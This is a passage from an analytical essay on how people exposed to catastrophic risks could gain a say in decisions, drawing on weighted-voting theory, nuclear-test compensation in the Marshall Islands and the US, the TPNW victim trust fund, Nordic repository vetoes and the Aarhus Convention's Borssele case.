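A small example shows why they prefer this to majority rule. Ten people vote on a plan that would benefit six of them by 1 unit each and harm the other four by 3 units each. The plan passes by six votes to four, although it does twice as much harm as good. If each vote counts for as much as the voter stands to gain or lose, the plan fails by 12 to 6.

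Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a general version. Let I(x) be how well a person fares under option x, and let f be a function that can give extra importance to gains for people who are badly off. In a choice between x and y, each person's vote has a weight of |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|. Option x then wins exactly when the total of f(I) across everyone is higher for x than for y. The results therefore cannot form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as sometimes happens under simple majority voting.

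The proof assumes that people vote for their own interests and that somebody can measure the stakes. A vote can still be useful once the stakes are known, because an official can know that a decision matters greatly to a village without knowing which option the village wants.

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue for the same conclusion on grounds of personal autonomy. In their example, three people vote on three proposals, each of which matters enormously to a different one of them and very little to the other two. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one and everybody loses what they care about most, whereas all three pass if votes are weighted by stakes.

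Unequal votes have an ugly history, and some egalitarians reject them whatever the justification. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* quotes Niko Kolodny's view that a procedure that gives anyone a say should give everyone an equal say, but defends weighting votes by how much each voter has at stake. The defence is most convincing if the weights change from one decision to the next, so that nobody is permanently above anybody else, and less convincing if the same countries are always the most exposed.

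Another worry is that rich people, who own things in many places, would have a stake in everything. Angell and Huseby answer that a large sum of money is not the same as a strong interest, and that influence matters more to people who have little control over their lives. They concede that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people. A body concerned with catastrophe can avoid most of this problem by counting deaths and not financial losses, though it would then overlook people who survive but lose their livelihoods.

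Goodin and Ana Tanasoca have suggested a compromise, which Angell and Huseby reject. Everyone would get the same total voting power and divide it among the decisions that affect them. This protects equality between people, but it would work badly for the most exposed. Someone threatened by famine, a pandemic and an AI disaster would have to split one vote three ways, while someone threatened only by the pandemic could use a whole vote on it.

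### The argument applied to the UN climate convention

Sharman (2025), in *Recognising differentiated affectedness within a global demos*, applies proportionality to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty under which states negotiate climate policy. The convention's bodies set rules, allocate resources and monitor progress, so they exercise authority over people as well as governments. Sharman thinks the consent of member states is too weak a basis for that authority because those states represent their own populations unevenly. The convention's institutions also say they want to be open and inclusive. Sharman concludes that they must therefore meet democratic standards, which raises the question of who belongs to the *demos*, the people entitled to share in the decisions.

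Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. For climate policy that means everyone on Earth, because the climate convention calls climate change a "common concern of humankind" and policies to deal with it will affect everyone in some way. But Sharman thinks giving everyone equal influence would be a mistake. A majority barely touched by climate change could override a minority who stand to lose their homes, and well-funded organisations would keep their informal influence despite formal equality. Sharman therefore thinks people should have more influence the more they are affected, and sees the convention already moving in this direction, because it has gradually recognised separate constituencies for Indigenous peoples, women, young people and others.

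Sharman admits that it is difficult to measure who is more affected. The political theorist David Held proposed a scale on which threats to life count as strong effects, lost opportunities to take part in economic, cultural and political life as moderate ones, and obstacles to self-development as weak. Experts can estimate the chance that a village will flood, but they have no objective way to value the loss of ancestral land or of a culture tied to it. The choice of criteria is political, and powerful institutions tend to make it. The ranking also depends on what is being negotiated, since talks on climate damage matter most to the people who will suffer it and talks on closing mines matter most to miners. Sharman concludes that affectedness is "subjective, socially constructed and malleable".

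Groups must then be able to argue their own case, which raises Goodin's problem again, because somebody has to decide who takes part. Sharman replies that everyone is already included when the problem is global, so the participants only have to settle how to share influence. But powerful groups can dominate that discussion too. Sharman calls these difficulties "compelling grounds" for rejecting proportionality, and keeps it only as an ideal to work towards. In practice, this means admitting new groups that consider themselves affected and revising the arrangements at intervals.

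This is sensible advice for speaking slots, where each new group takes a little time from the others. It is harder to follow with votes, because every vote given to one group dilutes everyone else's, and Sharman leaves open whether the argument holds equally for both. Catastrophic risk is easier to measure than climate harm in one respect, because death is the main harm, and people who disagree about the value of a landscape can still agree that an 80% chance of dying is worse than a 10% chance. They may dispute the percentages, as scientists dispute how much soot a nuclear war would produce, but evidence can narrow such disagreements.

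Because some risks reach everyone, there is also the opposite objection, that a risk to everyone gives nobody a special claim. But most catastrophes would not expose everyone equally. Australians would probably still have food after a nuclear war that starved most of the world, and a pandemic would kill more people in the countries that waited longest for a vaccine. The objection does hold for human extinction, which would kill everyone alive. Exposure to that risk gives each person a claim to a say, but gives no living group a better claim than another. A citizen of R who had opposed the risk could object as strongly as anyone in P or Q.

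### Vote shares for P, Q and R

The invented countries from the previous section show what these principles would mean in an actual institution. A disaster would kill 40% of P's 1 billion people, 80% of Q's 10 million and 10% of R's 300 million. R builds the technology. The table shows each country's share of the votes under four rules.

| Basis for votes | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
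| Population | 76.3% | 0.8% | 22.9% |
| Expected deaths | 91.3% | 1.8% | 6.8% |
| Technical capability | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Q's people face the highest individual risk, yet Q gets almost no say under any rule except one state, one vote. This is true even of the rule based on expected deaths, which applies the proportional principle to risk of death. If each person's vote equals their chance of dying, someone in Q has 0.8 of a vote, someone in P has 0.4 and someone in R has 0.1. Each citizen of Q then has twice the say of a citizen of P, but P has a hundred times as many people.

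Q also has less power than its share suggests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey give the example of a voter with one vote facing three others with two votes each. Any two of the others have a majority, so the single vote never changes the result. With 76% or 91% of the votes, P would decide every majority vote alone, so neither Q's votes nor R's could change the result.

Basing the shares on risk per person would go to the opposite extreme, giving Q 62% of the votes and letting 10 million people overrule 1.3 billion. Giving each state an equal vote avoids both extremes in this example, but only because there are three countries. In a body of 190, Q's vote would be worth about 0.5% of the total.

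A guaranteed minimum is a better solution. Suppose a council has 30 seats. Each country gets five, and the other 15 are divided in proportion to expected deaths, rounded to whole seats. P has 19 seats, Q has five and R has six. Under simple majority rule, P still decides everything, and Q's seats give it little more than the right to speak. If decisions need two-thirds of the seats, or 20, P must win over either Q or R. Q and R together have the 11 seats needed to block P, but Q cannot stop something that both P and R want. The guarantee works only with a suitable voting rule, so a designer has to choose the two together.

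Giving seats to countries can still leave groups within them unrepresented. The 2.5 million people living around R's plants face the same risk as the people of Q, but they make up less than 1% of R's population, so R's delegates could ignore them with little political consequence. *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (2017) identifies how differences within countries relate to differences across them as critical to a fair allocation of votes. If a country's people are deeply divided over a risk, extra votes for its government may strengthen the wrong side. The people around the plants might therefore need a seat of their own.

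These shares all assume that R has agreed to be bound by the council. The bottom row of the table shows what happens if it has not.

### Why a say as well as protection

Fairness is the most familiar reason for representation, but by itself it supports only a claim to better treatment. R takes a risk for its own purposes, and most of the people it might kill live elsewhere. R could treat them more fairly without giving up any power, for example by paying for food stores in P and hospitals in Q. Fairness supports giving them a say only if R cannot be trusted to treat them better unprompted.

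R's incentives suggest that it cannot. A one in a hundred chance of disaster each year means 4.38 million expected deaths a year, of which only 300,000 are in R. A government that counts only its own citizens therefore considers about 7% of the harm. It would refuse to remove the danger at a cost it considered equal to a million lives, although doing so would save more than four times as many. Giving P and Q votes would bring the other 93% of the deaths into the decision.

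Exposed groups can also have bad incentives, so people fear that they would block useful technology. If R's technology also cured a common disease in P and R but did nothing for Q, Q would lose nothing by refusing it. A veto would let Q ignore patients abroad, just as R had ignored deaths abroad. Proportional votes are fairer here because they count the patients' stake in a cure alongside everyone's stake in avoiding disaster. A guaranteed minimum would also let Q bargain for safeguards without giving it a veto.

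This only partly answers the objection. Small states acting together could reach a blocking minority and hold up a vaccine for months, and people would die because of the delay. The power to refuse is easiest to justify when a decision would place the danger on one particular group and the decision-makers have alternatives. The islanders were in that position when officials moved the remaining British tests to Kiritimati to save time.

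Exposed people also know things that planners do not. Residents of Kiritimati could have told the military that families would lift their tarpaulins to look out if nobody explained the danger. Sharman lists local knowledge and lived experience among the strengths of affected persons' organisations. This knowledge is most useful for judging how a disaster would affect a particular place, because residents know details such as which villages have grain or which roads flood. It is little help in estimating how likely the disaster is, and nobody has lived experience of a nuclear winter.

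Those limits lead some people to conclude that experts should decide. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that technical knowledge helps people judge whether a policy will achieve its aims but gives them no right to represent other people's interests. They think experts should have influence by persuading the people who vote. This reply works well where interests conflict, as they do over who gets a vaccine first, but less well where people disagree only about how to reach a shared goal. In such cases, they accept that better-informed people might have more power. Preventing human extinction comes close to being a shared goal of this kind, so the argument for expert control is strongest for the worst catastrophes. Even there, people disagree about how much risk is worth taking for the benefits, and expertise in virology or computing does not settle that disagreement.

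Self-determination is a reason to represent exposed groups even if representing them does not improve decisions. People have an interest in governing their own lives, and a foreign government that puts those lives at risk takes some of that control away. In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All Affected Principle* (2024), Mark Warren bases his version of the all-affected principle on this interest and on people's interest in developing themselves. R's citizens can also claim self-determination, especially if they voted for the technology. But their claim is much weaker for a decision that could kill 400 million people in P than for one whose effects stay in R, just as a person's freedom of movement does not include a freedom to injure others.

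Self-determination cannot help people who are not yet born. Brighouse and Fleurbaey hold that future people's interests still deserve representation in proportion to what they have at stake, and would entrust those interests to the whole electorate. This avoids estimating how many future people there will be, but it leaves them dependent on the goodwill of living voters.

Secrecy and speed set practical limits on how exposed groups can take part in decisions. Hickey, drawing on John Paul Lederach's work on peace talks, notes that early negotiations often need confidentiality. A government under nuclear attack would have minutes to respond and could consult nobody. But governments write the rules for such a response over years, and exposed groups could take part in writing them. Secrecy also tends to cover less than officials suggest. Parliament heard about Britain's hydrogen bomb tests months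 before the first explosion, but nobody consulted the islanders in that time.

Some information has to stay secret, such as the design of a weapon or a method for making a pathogen more dangerous. An institution can give a few of a group's representatives security clearance and a vote, but they cannot tell the people they represent what they have learned. Those people then have no good way to judge whether their representatives voted well, which makes the representatives less accountable to them.

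## Nuclear governance: testimony, compensation and local consent

Nuclear technology has had international institutions since the 1950s, so it has the longest record of what exposed groups asked for and received. Many received a hearing or some money, but only a few towns in Sweden and Finland received the power to refuse a nuclear facility.

### Seats for the most advanced states

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material into weapons. A 35-member Board of Governors makes most decisions between the yearly meetings of all member states. Under Article VI of the agency's statute, each outgoing board must designate the ten states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes producing raw materials such as uranium. If any of eight world regions has no state among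 the ten, the board must add the most advanced state in that region. These designations normally fill 13 seats, mostly with the same states each year. The full membership elects the other 22 governors by region for two-year terms.

Each governor has one vote, and a simple majority settles most questions, so the 13 designated states cannot run the agency alone. They can block spending, however, because the size of the budget needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If all 35 governors vote, 24 must agree and 12 can block it. The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, but harm from those tests does not count toward a seat under the statute. The country would have to compete for an elected seat with the rest of South East Asia and the Pacific, a region guaranteed only one.

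The rule made sense for an agency founded in 1957 to share and inspect nuclear technology, because it needed the states that possessed that technology. Those states are also exposed to accidents at their own reactors. But a state's nuclear capability is a poor guide to its exposure. Belarus had no nuclear power station in 1986, yet some of the heaviest fallout from Chernobyl landed there. Reforming the board would also leave the largest risk, nuclear war, untouched, because the IAEA has no authority over how nuclear-armed states plan to use their weapons. Each of those governments makes its own plans, and the countries that would go hungry after a nuclear war have no part in the decision.

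### The Marshall Islands

The United States conducted 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, and for most of that time it was also the islands' UN trustee. On 1 March 1954 it detonated Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb, at Bikini atoll. The yield of about 15 megatons was more than twice what the designers had expected, and fallout fell on the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utrik. The military evacuated the residents two to three days later.

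On 20 April, Marshallese leaders petitioned the UN to have the tests stopped immediately. In case the UN considered the tests unavoidable, they also asked for evacuation before each explosion, safety instruction, and money for people who had to leave their homes. In July the Trusteeship Council expressed regret and urged the United States to take precautions and compensate for losses, but let the tests continue. The United States exploded 50 more bombs in the islands in 1956 and 1958. The Marshallese did better than the Samoans would two years later, since the Council took up many of their fallback requests. Their main request had little chance because the United States sat on the Trusteeship Council and had a veto in the Security Council, which had final authority over the territory.

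Under the compact that brought the Marshall Islands self-government in 1986, the United States put $150 million into a fund for the damage done by the tests. The fund was to pay about $184 million over 15 years to the people of Bikini, Enewetak, Rongelap and Utrik, and it set aside about $46 million for awards by a new Nuclear Claims Tribunal. In return, the Marshall Islands' government agreed that this fully settled all claims, past and future, and that American courts would no longer hear them.

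The tribunal made illness claims fairly easy to prove. It presumed that radiation had caused certain listed diseases, so a claimant who had lived in the islands during the tests and had one of them did not have to show which bomb had caused it. It awarded about $96 million to some 2,000 people and paid roughly three-quarters of it from what remained of the fund. For contaminated and lost land, it awarded more than $2 billion to the people of the four atolls but paid less than $4 million, or under 0.2%, before the money ran out. The tribunal had no power to make the United States pay the awards.

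The settlement also closed most other ways of getting the money. It allowed the Marshall Islands to ask Congress for more if new information made the original terms "manifestly inadequate". The Marshall Islands government asked in 2000, but the State Department advised in 2005 that the request did not meet that standard, and Congress did not pay the awards. Bikini and Enewetak landowners sued, but an American appeals court ruled in 2009 that the settlement barred their claims, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010. Their own government had given up their right to sue in the terms of self-government. A state can therefore represent an exposed group poorly even when it sincerely supports the group.

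A renewed compact, which Congress approved in 2024, promised about $2.3 billion over 20 years, including about $700 million for a trust fund that can help communities harmed by the tests. The United States did not call this compensation and still holds that the 1986 agreement settled every claim. The Marshall Islands had more bargaining power this time because the compact also gives the American military exclusive access to the islands' waters during a period of rivalry with China. This strategic position probably helped the islanders more than any of their formal rights did, but few exposed groups have such an advantage.

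In April 2014 the Marshall Islands also filed cases at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states, arguing that they had failed in their duty to negotiate disarmament in good faith. It asked for no money. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, so the other six, including the United States, could ignore the cases. In October 2016 the court dismissed the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan without deciding whether they had broken the law. It held that there had been no legal dispute when the Marshall Islands filed, because the country's statements at conferences had not made clear to each of the three states that it was accusing them. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it.

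Sending each government a formal letter of complaint before filing might have cured that defect, and anyone planning a similar case should do so. A letter would probably not be enough against Britain, which has since narrowed its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. The case put an island state's argument before the court's judges, several of whom would have let it proceed to a full hearing, but it gave the people of Rongelap no influence over any country's nuclear policy.

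### Compensation inside the United States

The United States also exposed its own citizens to radiation. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) counts 928 American nuclear tests in the continental United States, in addition to those in the Pacific. In the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA) of 1990, Congress apologised to people harmed by the tests and by uranium mining and offered them fixed payments.

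RECA originally covered three kinds of claimant. Uranium workers could receive $100,000, people who had taken part in atmospheric tests $75,000, and "downwinders" $50,000. Downwinders qualified if they had lived in a listed county of Utah, Nevada or Arizona during the tests and had developed a listed disease. Claimants did not have to prove what had caused their illness. By 2024 the programme had approved about $2.6 billion for roughly 41,000 people.

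The lists made claims simple but excluded everyone just outside them. New Mexico residents who lived downwind of the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945 got nothing, and neither did people in Guam. Uranium workers qualified only if they had worked before the end of 1971, when the government stopped buying ore for weapons. This cut-off makes sense if the payments are for work done for the government, but less sense as a measure of exposure, since miners who started in 1972 breathed the same dust.

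The excluded groups had to lobby for inclusion. The Senate voted 69 to 30 in March 2024 to expand the programme, but the House of Representatives never voted on the bill and RECA lapsed in June. Congress revived it in July 2025 as part of a large budget law. The law raised payments to downwinders to $100,000 and extended coverage to Idaho, the rest of Utah and New Mexico, where people downwind of the Trinity test had waited 80 years. It also moved the cut-off for uranium workers to the end of 1990 and created a new category for people living near waste from the wartime bomb programme in parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska. Claims must arrive by the end of 2027.

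RECA still excludes Guam, whose House delegate can speak and sit on committees but cannot vote on the final passage of a bill. Missouri, by contrast, has two senators, one of whom made RECA his cause. Votes do not explain everything, since downwinders in Colorado and Montana also missed out despite having senators. Still, RECA shows how vulnerable compensation is when claimants have no say over its terms. Congress, the legislature that caused the harm, also decides who counts as harmed and can let the programme lapse.

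### A treaty for victims

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons makes victims' own governments responsible for helping them. According to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026), it has 75 parties, and another 26 states have signed without ratifying. Article 6 requires each party to provide people harmed by nuclear use or testing with medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support, and to help them take part in social and economic life. Each party must also take steps to clean up contaminated land. Article 7 obliges other parties to help if they can, and gives a particular duty to any party that has used or tested nuclear weapons.

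No government that tested nuclear weapons has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), so the treaty's duty on testing states to assist affected ones currently binds nobody. If the Marshall Islands joined, it would take on legal responsibility for its own victims, while the United States would owe nothing under the treaty. Brown (2026), in *An Analysis of the TPNW's Implementation and Potential for Impact*, published by the British American Security Information Council, a think tank, says that Articles 6 and 7 have kept the Marshall Islands from joining. Affected states run the hospitals and control the land, which is a practical reason to give them the primary responsibility. But this places the first obligation on the poorest government involved, and it works only if others send money.

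That is the purpose of the proposed international trust fund. The parties agreed in 2022 to discuss whether a fund was feasible, and in 2023 they asked for recommendations. The *Report of the Co-Chairs of the informal working group* (2025), written by Kazakhstan and Kiribati for the Third Meeting of States Parties to the TPNW, is the fullest account of what happened next. Kazakhstan has an interest in the fund because the Soviet Union conducted about 456 nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. Other countries and UN bodies have paid for useful projects there, including studies of genetic changes in survivors' descendants, but the co-chairs describe these projects as unsystematic and short-lived.

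Communities from the Asia-Pacific region and Central Asia told the co-chairs that they wanted to be involved at every stage of the fund's work. They asked for an advisory panel within its governing body and for members of that body to consult regularly with young people and civil society groups from the affected areas. They also wanted strong oversight, and many wanted the fund to take money from any willing donor. The states disagreed about how far to involve communities, campaign groups and academics, and about whether states outside the treaty should be able to contribute.

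The co-chairs' draft principles settle these disagreements largely in the states' favour. Communities can expect consultation "as appropriate", and survivors' organisations may help carry out projects. The parties would consider gender balance and a fair spread of regions when choosing the governing body. Exposure is not a criterion, so the body could include no one from a place where a nuclear bomb exploded. The co-chairs had asked in their survey how people might appeal against the fund's decisions, but their list of topics for the draft rules does not include appeals. The governing body would answer to the states through their meetings, so a community whose application failed would have to persuade a friendly government to complain.

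### Who would decide on the grants

Lawyers and researchers have suggested ways to give communities more than this. *Designing a Trust Fund to Maximize the Humanitarian Impact of the TPNW* (2025), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, offers two models. In one, community representatives sit on the committee that awards grants and take full part in its discussions, but only states vote. In the other, a separate panel of communities and other outside groups reviews applications and makes recommendations to a committee of states. The table compares these models with the other proposals and with two existing UN funds that the clinic examined.

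| Arrangement | Who decides on grants | What affected people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Co-chairs' draft principles | A governing body chosen by states | Expect to be consulted "as appropriate" |
| Communities' request | A governing body with an advisory panel inside it | Advise through the panel |
| Harvard clinic, joint committee | States on the committee | Sit and speak without a vote |
| Harvard clinic, separate panel | A committee of states | Review applications and recommend |
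| UN disability fund | UN bodies, three donors and two outside members | Hold one of the deciding places, through an alliance of disabled people's organisations |
| UN torture victims' fund | The UN human rights chief, advised by independent experts | No place reserved for them |

The disability fund is the only arrangement in the table that includes an organisation of affected people among its decision-makers. The organisation's single representative is heavily outnumbered, but donors have still contributed, which weakens the argument that states would refuse to share control of their money.

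The clinic's reasons for including communities would also support giving them a vote. It argues that communities know what they need, that they are more likely to trust and help a project they helped choose, and that human rights law requires their participation in decisions about their lives. Yet it leaves the final decision to states. One possible defence is that survivors' organisations would be judging their own applications, since the clinic recommends letting them apply for grants. Requiring members to leave the room when the committee discusses their organisation would deal with that. States have the same conflict of interest, since affected governments would also be applying.

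A separate panel may still suit communities better than a seat without a vote. Its members could agree on a position without diplomats present, and if the panel published its recommendations, everyone could see when states ignored them. On a joint committee, a single community member might find it hard to contradict the governments that fund the work. The clinic wants states to take the panel's advice "heavily into account", but enforcing that requires a rule, such as a duty to give written reasons for rejecting a recommendation.

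*Steps Towards a Voluntary Trust Fund* (Atwood and Delaflora Cassol, 2026), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), outlines three options for setting up the fund. It draws on four existing funds, for the arms trade, arms regulation, disaster preparedness in Asia and the Pacific, and victims of trafficking. These are useful models for raising and managing voluntary contributions. The report does not draw on the disability fund, which is the better model for deciding who should sit on the board.

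Brown thinks consultation is too weak and wants affected communities to have "meaningful authority and ownership" over priorities, money and how results are judged. She warns that participation without decision-making power may become symbolic. Much of her criticism concerns language. The treaty imposes duties, but in the documents they have produced since, states tend to "encourage" action, list what assistance "could" include, and promise to examine whether measures are feasible. The documents often leave out who must act and by when. They also refer constantly to "affected communities" without defining the term, and representatives can't be appointed for a group until it is clear who belongs to it.

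Brown accepts that soft wording helps states with different views stay in agreement, and that a strict definition of a victim could exclude people whose circumstances the drafters had not imagined. RECA's county lines, for example, excluded New Mexico for 35 years. But an open definition lets each government choose which communities to recognise. A middle course would name the test sites and populations already known to be affected, giving those groups something definite to rely on straight away, and let others apply.

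### The 2026 Review Conference

In March 2025 the parties decided to discuss the fund's rules further and aim to create it, "if possible", at the treaty's first Review Conference, which opened in New York on 30 November 2026. FAS notes that the working group had to report on the technical provisions at least four months before the conference.

Survivors were prominent in the months before the conference. しんぶん赤旗's *核被害者支援の基金創設を* (2026), a report in the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, describes a UN meeting on 1 September as the first international conference on assistance to nuclear victims. Masako Wada spoke there on behalf of victims. She is an official of Nihon Hidankyo, the confederation of Japanese atomic bomb survivors. Survivors run Hidankyo, so she represented an affected persons' organisation, unlike the Nagasaki doctor on the UN's scientific panel.

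At the Review Conference, each theme had a little over an hour. *声を上げる世界の核被害者* (川崎, 2026), a newsletter by the Japanese campaigner Akira Kawasaki, explains that the states leading the relevant working group reported first, then other states gave their views, and then civil society spoke. On 2 December the speakers on victim assistance included Aboriginal Australians and Mā'ohi people from French Polynesia affected by nuclear tests, Korean survivors of the atomic bombings, a youth group from Kazakhstan, and a group supporting Japanese fishermen caught in the fallout from the Bikini tests.

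This range of testimony would have been unthinkable at the Trusteeship Council in 1954. But governments stated their positions before hearing from the people concerned, which limited the testimony's effect. Changing the order of speakers would not transform the result, because most delegations arrive with instructions from their capitals. It would require no extra resources, though, and would at least oblige states to respond to what survivors had said.

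The fund was still undecided that day, two days before the conference was due to close. *核禁条約再検討会議成功へ* (遠藤, 2026), also in the Communist Party's newspaper, reports a conversation with Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief. She said that the fund's creation was expected and that the UN would consider its own role if states went ahead. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan reaffirms nuclear disarmament commitment at first TPNW review conference* reports that Kazakhstan and Kiribati were still pressing for the fund.

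Communities' power over the fund would depend on its rules, specifically on who appoints the governing body, whether communities have seats on it, and whether those seats come with a vote. The date of the first grant also matters, because many survivors of atmospheric testing are now in their seventies or older.

### Does it matter that no nuclear-armed state has joined?

Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026) confirms that none of the nine nuclear-armed states is a party to the treaty. Critics conclude that neither the people represented at its meetings nor those they address have any influence over the weapons. NATO's governments said in 2017 that the treaty conflicted with the existing arms control system, which rests on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Brown points out the practical problem that the states most responsible for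 the harm contribute nothing to repairing it.

Supporters can reply that including nuclear-armed states in negotiations has not achieved much lately. The NPT includes the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain, yet its review conference in May 2026 ended without agreement, the third in a row to fail. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators kept weakening the text and still could not adopt it. Victims also need treatment whether or not the governments that tested the bombs take part. A clinic on Kiritimati needs a donor, and several states outside the treaty have told the co-chairs that they might contribute.

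The reply holds for assistance but does little for people exposed to a future war. They need influence over the number of weapons, the targets and the rules for launching, and the treaty cannot provide that influence while every state that makes those decisions stays outside it. Its supporters hope that it will stigmatise the weapons and eventually change those states' policies. That may happen, but it would be outside pressure and would not give anyone a recognised right to take part in the decisions.

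The nuclear-armed states' absence also makes it hard to decide whether the fund should take their money. The draft principles would exclude contributions from "entities associated with the production or development of nuclear weapons". Read strictly, this would exclude the governments that caused the damage. Tomoko Tamura, the Japanese Communist leader, told Nakamitsu that the states that tested must not be absolved of responsibility. An anonymous contribution from one of them might absolve it. The fund could accept such money on condition that the payment settled no claims. The Marshall Islands' experience since 1986 is a good reason to put that condition in writing.

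### Local consent in Sweden and Finland

In February 1946 an American naval officer asked the 167 people of Bikini to leave their atoll so that the United States could test bombs there, which he said was for the good of mankind. Their leader agreed, and the United States treated this as consent. The islanders had no lawyer, no independent information and no realistic way to refuse. Sweden and Finland have since obtained consent from people who did have these things, in choosing where to bury spent nuclear fuel.

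In Sweden, the government can normally license a repository only if the host municipality's council agrees. It may override a refusal if the project is of the greatest national importance and no suitable site is available elsewhere, but it has not used this power for spent fuel. Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 has no such exception, so the government cannot grant a repository approval in principle unless the host municipality is in favour. In both countries, a council of a few dozen ordinary politicians can stop a project that the whole country needs.

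Storuman and Malå, in northern Sweden, held referendums in 1995 and 1997, and majorities voted against letting the industry's waste company, SKB, continue its investigations. The votes were only advisory, but SKB left both places and eventually chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar. Östhammar's council approved the repository by 38 votes to 7 in October 2020, and the national government approved it in January 2022. In Finland, the council of Eurajoki voted 20 to 7 in favour of a repository in January 2000, and Parliament endorsed the project the following year by 159 to 3.

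Public money made the Swedish veto more useful. Reactor owners pay into a national Nuclear Waste Fund, which funded candidate municipalities to hire staff, consult experts and inform residents. From the mid-2000s it also supported environmental organisations, some of which used the money to question whether the copper canisters holding the fuel would corrode faster than SKB claimed. In 2018 a Swedish environmental court advised the government not to approve the project until SKB had dealt with that question, and SKB had to supply more evidence. The delay annoyed the industry, but the councillors in Östhammar were far better informed when they voted than they would otherwise have been.

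Critics say that consent of this kind is partly bought. Östhammar and Eurajoki already had nuclear power stations, so many residents worked in the industry or knew people who did, and the municipalities stood to gain jobs and, in Eurajoki's case, property tax. Neither vote shows how a typical town would decide. But residents with experience of a technology may also judge it more accurately than people without it, and the refusals in Storuman and Malå show that the prospect of economic gain did not secure consent everywhere. The case for the veto is weaker for people outside the municipal boundary. Neighbouring municipalities bear some of the risk but have no veto and receive only some of the benefits, and nobody could consult the people who will live above the fuel in 10,000 years.

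A municipal veto works because a repository, like a bomb test, needs a particular piece of land. A similar veto could protect the residents of a town asked to host missiles or a laboratory for dangerous pathogens. People who might starve because of a war on another continent have no land that anyone needs permission to use, so their influence would have to come from votes in a shared institution.

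## Environmental governance: procedural rights and seats for vulnerable states

Environmental governance gives exposed people who have no veto like Östhammar's two ways to influence decisions. Individuals have legal rights to find out about hazardous projects, comment on them and go to court, and vulnerable states have seats on the bodies that negotiate climate policy and distribute money.

### The three rights in the Aarhus Convention

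The Aarhus Convention is a 1998 treaty that covers most of Europe and parts of Central Asia. Martins (2026), in *Aarhus Convention*, summarizes it as granting rights to obtain environmental information, to take part in decisions and to have access to justice.

Under the convention, anyone may ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason, and the authority must normally answer within a month. Before it licenses certain activities, including nuclear power stations and large chemical works, the authority must inform the "public concerned", show them the relevant documents, invite comments and take "due account" of them. If officials ignore either right, people can seek a review by a court or another independent body, and the review must not be prohibitively expensive. The convention does not give the public a vote on the decision or the power to block it.

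Sharman points out that the "public concerned" means anyone whom a decision affects or is likely to affect, or who has an interest in it, regardless of nationality or residence. This is close to the all-affected principle, but it gives people consultation rather than a vote, so the group doesn't have to be fixed in advance.

The convention is weakest on the largest hazards. Governments may exempt projects that serve national defence, and may withhold information if releasing it would harm defence or public security. The Dutch public has a right to comment on a reactor, but not on the American nuclear bombs widely believed to be stored at a Dutch air base. Martins complains that authorities also cite "security" or "competition" when people ask about pollution from military activity and data centres. Security is sometimes a good reason to refuse a request, but the authority refusing it often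 has its own reasons for secrecy.

### A complaint about the Borssele nuclear plant

The Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee, made up of nine independent experts, mostly lawyers, hears complaints that a government has broken the convention. Members of the public and campaign groups can submit complaints for free. They usually go to their national courts first, although Landmark Chambers' *The Compliance Committee and the exhaustion of domestic remedies* explains that the committee does not strictly require this. The committee's *Findings and recommendations with regard to communication ACCC/C/2014/104* (2019) shows how one case proceeded.

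The Borssele reactor in the Netherlands opened in 1973 with an indefinite licence and a safety report that assumed a 40-year life. In 2006 the government signed an agreement letting the operator run the plant until the end of 2033. The government promised not to legislate for an earlier closure, and to compensate the operator if it did. Parliament wrote the 2033 date into law in 2010. The public had its first chance to comment in late 2012, when the operator needed a change to its licence. People had six weeks to read the documents and respond, and officials held one evening meeting near the plant. The ministry approved the change in March 2013.

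Greenpeace Netherlands lost its appeal in the country's highest administrative court in February 2014 and complained to the committee that May. The committee provisionally accepted the complaint within two months. It forwarded the papers to the Dutch government in September, received a reply in February 2015 and held a hearing that October. Written questions and answers continued until April 2017. Both sides saw draft findings in May 2018, and the committee adopted the final version on 4 October, almost four and a half years after the complaint.

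The government argued that it had not extended anything, since the original licence had no end date, and that the 2006 agreement had actually shortened the plant's life. But the committee held that how long a plant may run is one of its operating conditions, and found it "inconceivable" that going from 40 to 60 years could lack the potential for significant environmental effects. The public should therefore have had a say while "all options are open". By 2012 the plant's lifetime was no longer open to decision. When the minister answered public comments on it, he repeatedly said that the shutdown date had already been decided. Officials could still have refused the licence on safety grounds, but the committee did not accept that as an open choice. Parliament had invited selected stakeholders to comment before 2010, but the committee did not count that as public participation.

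Greenpeace won, but Borssele kept running because the committee cannot cancel a licence. The committee instead recommended that the Netherlands change its law to guarantee proper participation in similar decisions in future. The government proposed to make its standard consultation procedure compulsory. In its *First progress review of the implementation of the Committee's findings and recommendations* (2020), the committee pointed out that officials had followed that procedure in 2012 but still broken the convention because they did so too late. Haverkamp (2022), a campaigner on nuclear power, reported that the amended law covered only a plant's period of operation and that the committee had still not found the Netherlands in compliance. Dutch ministers have since said that they want Borssele to run beyond 2033. Greenpeace's case will have had some effect if ministers consult the public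 before committing themselves to the operator.

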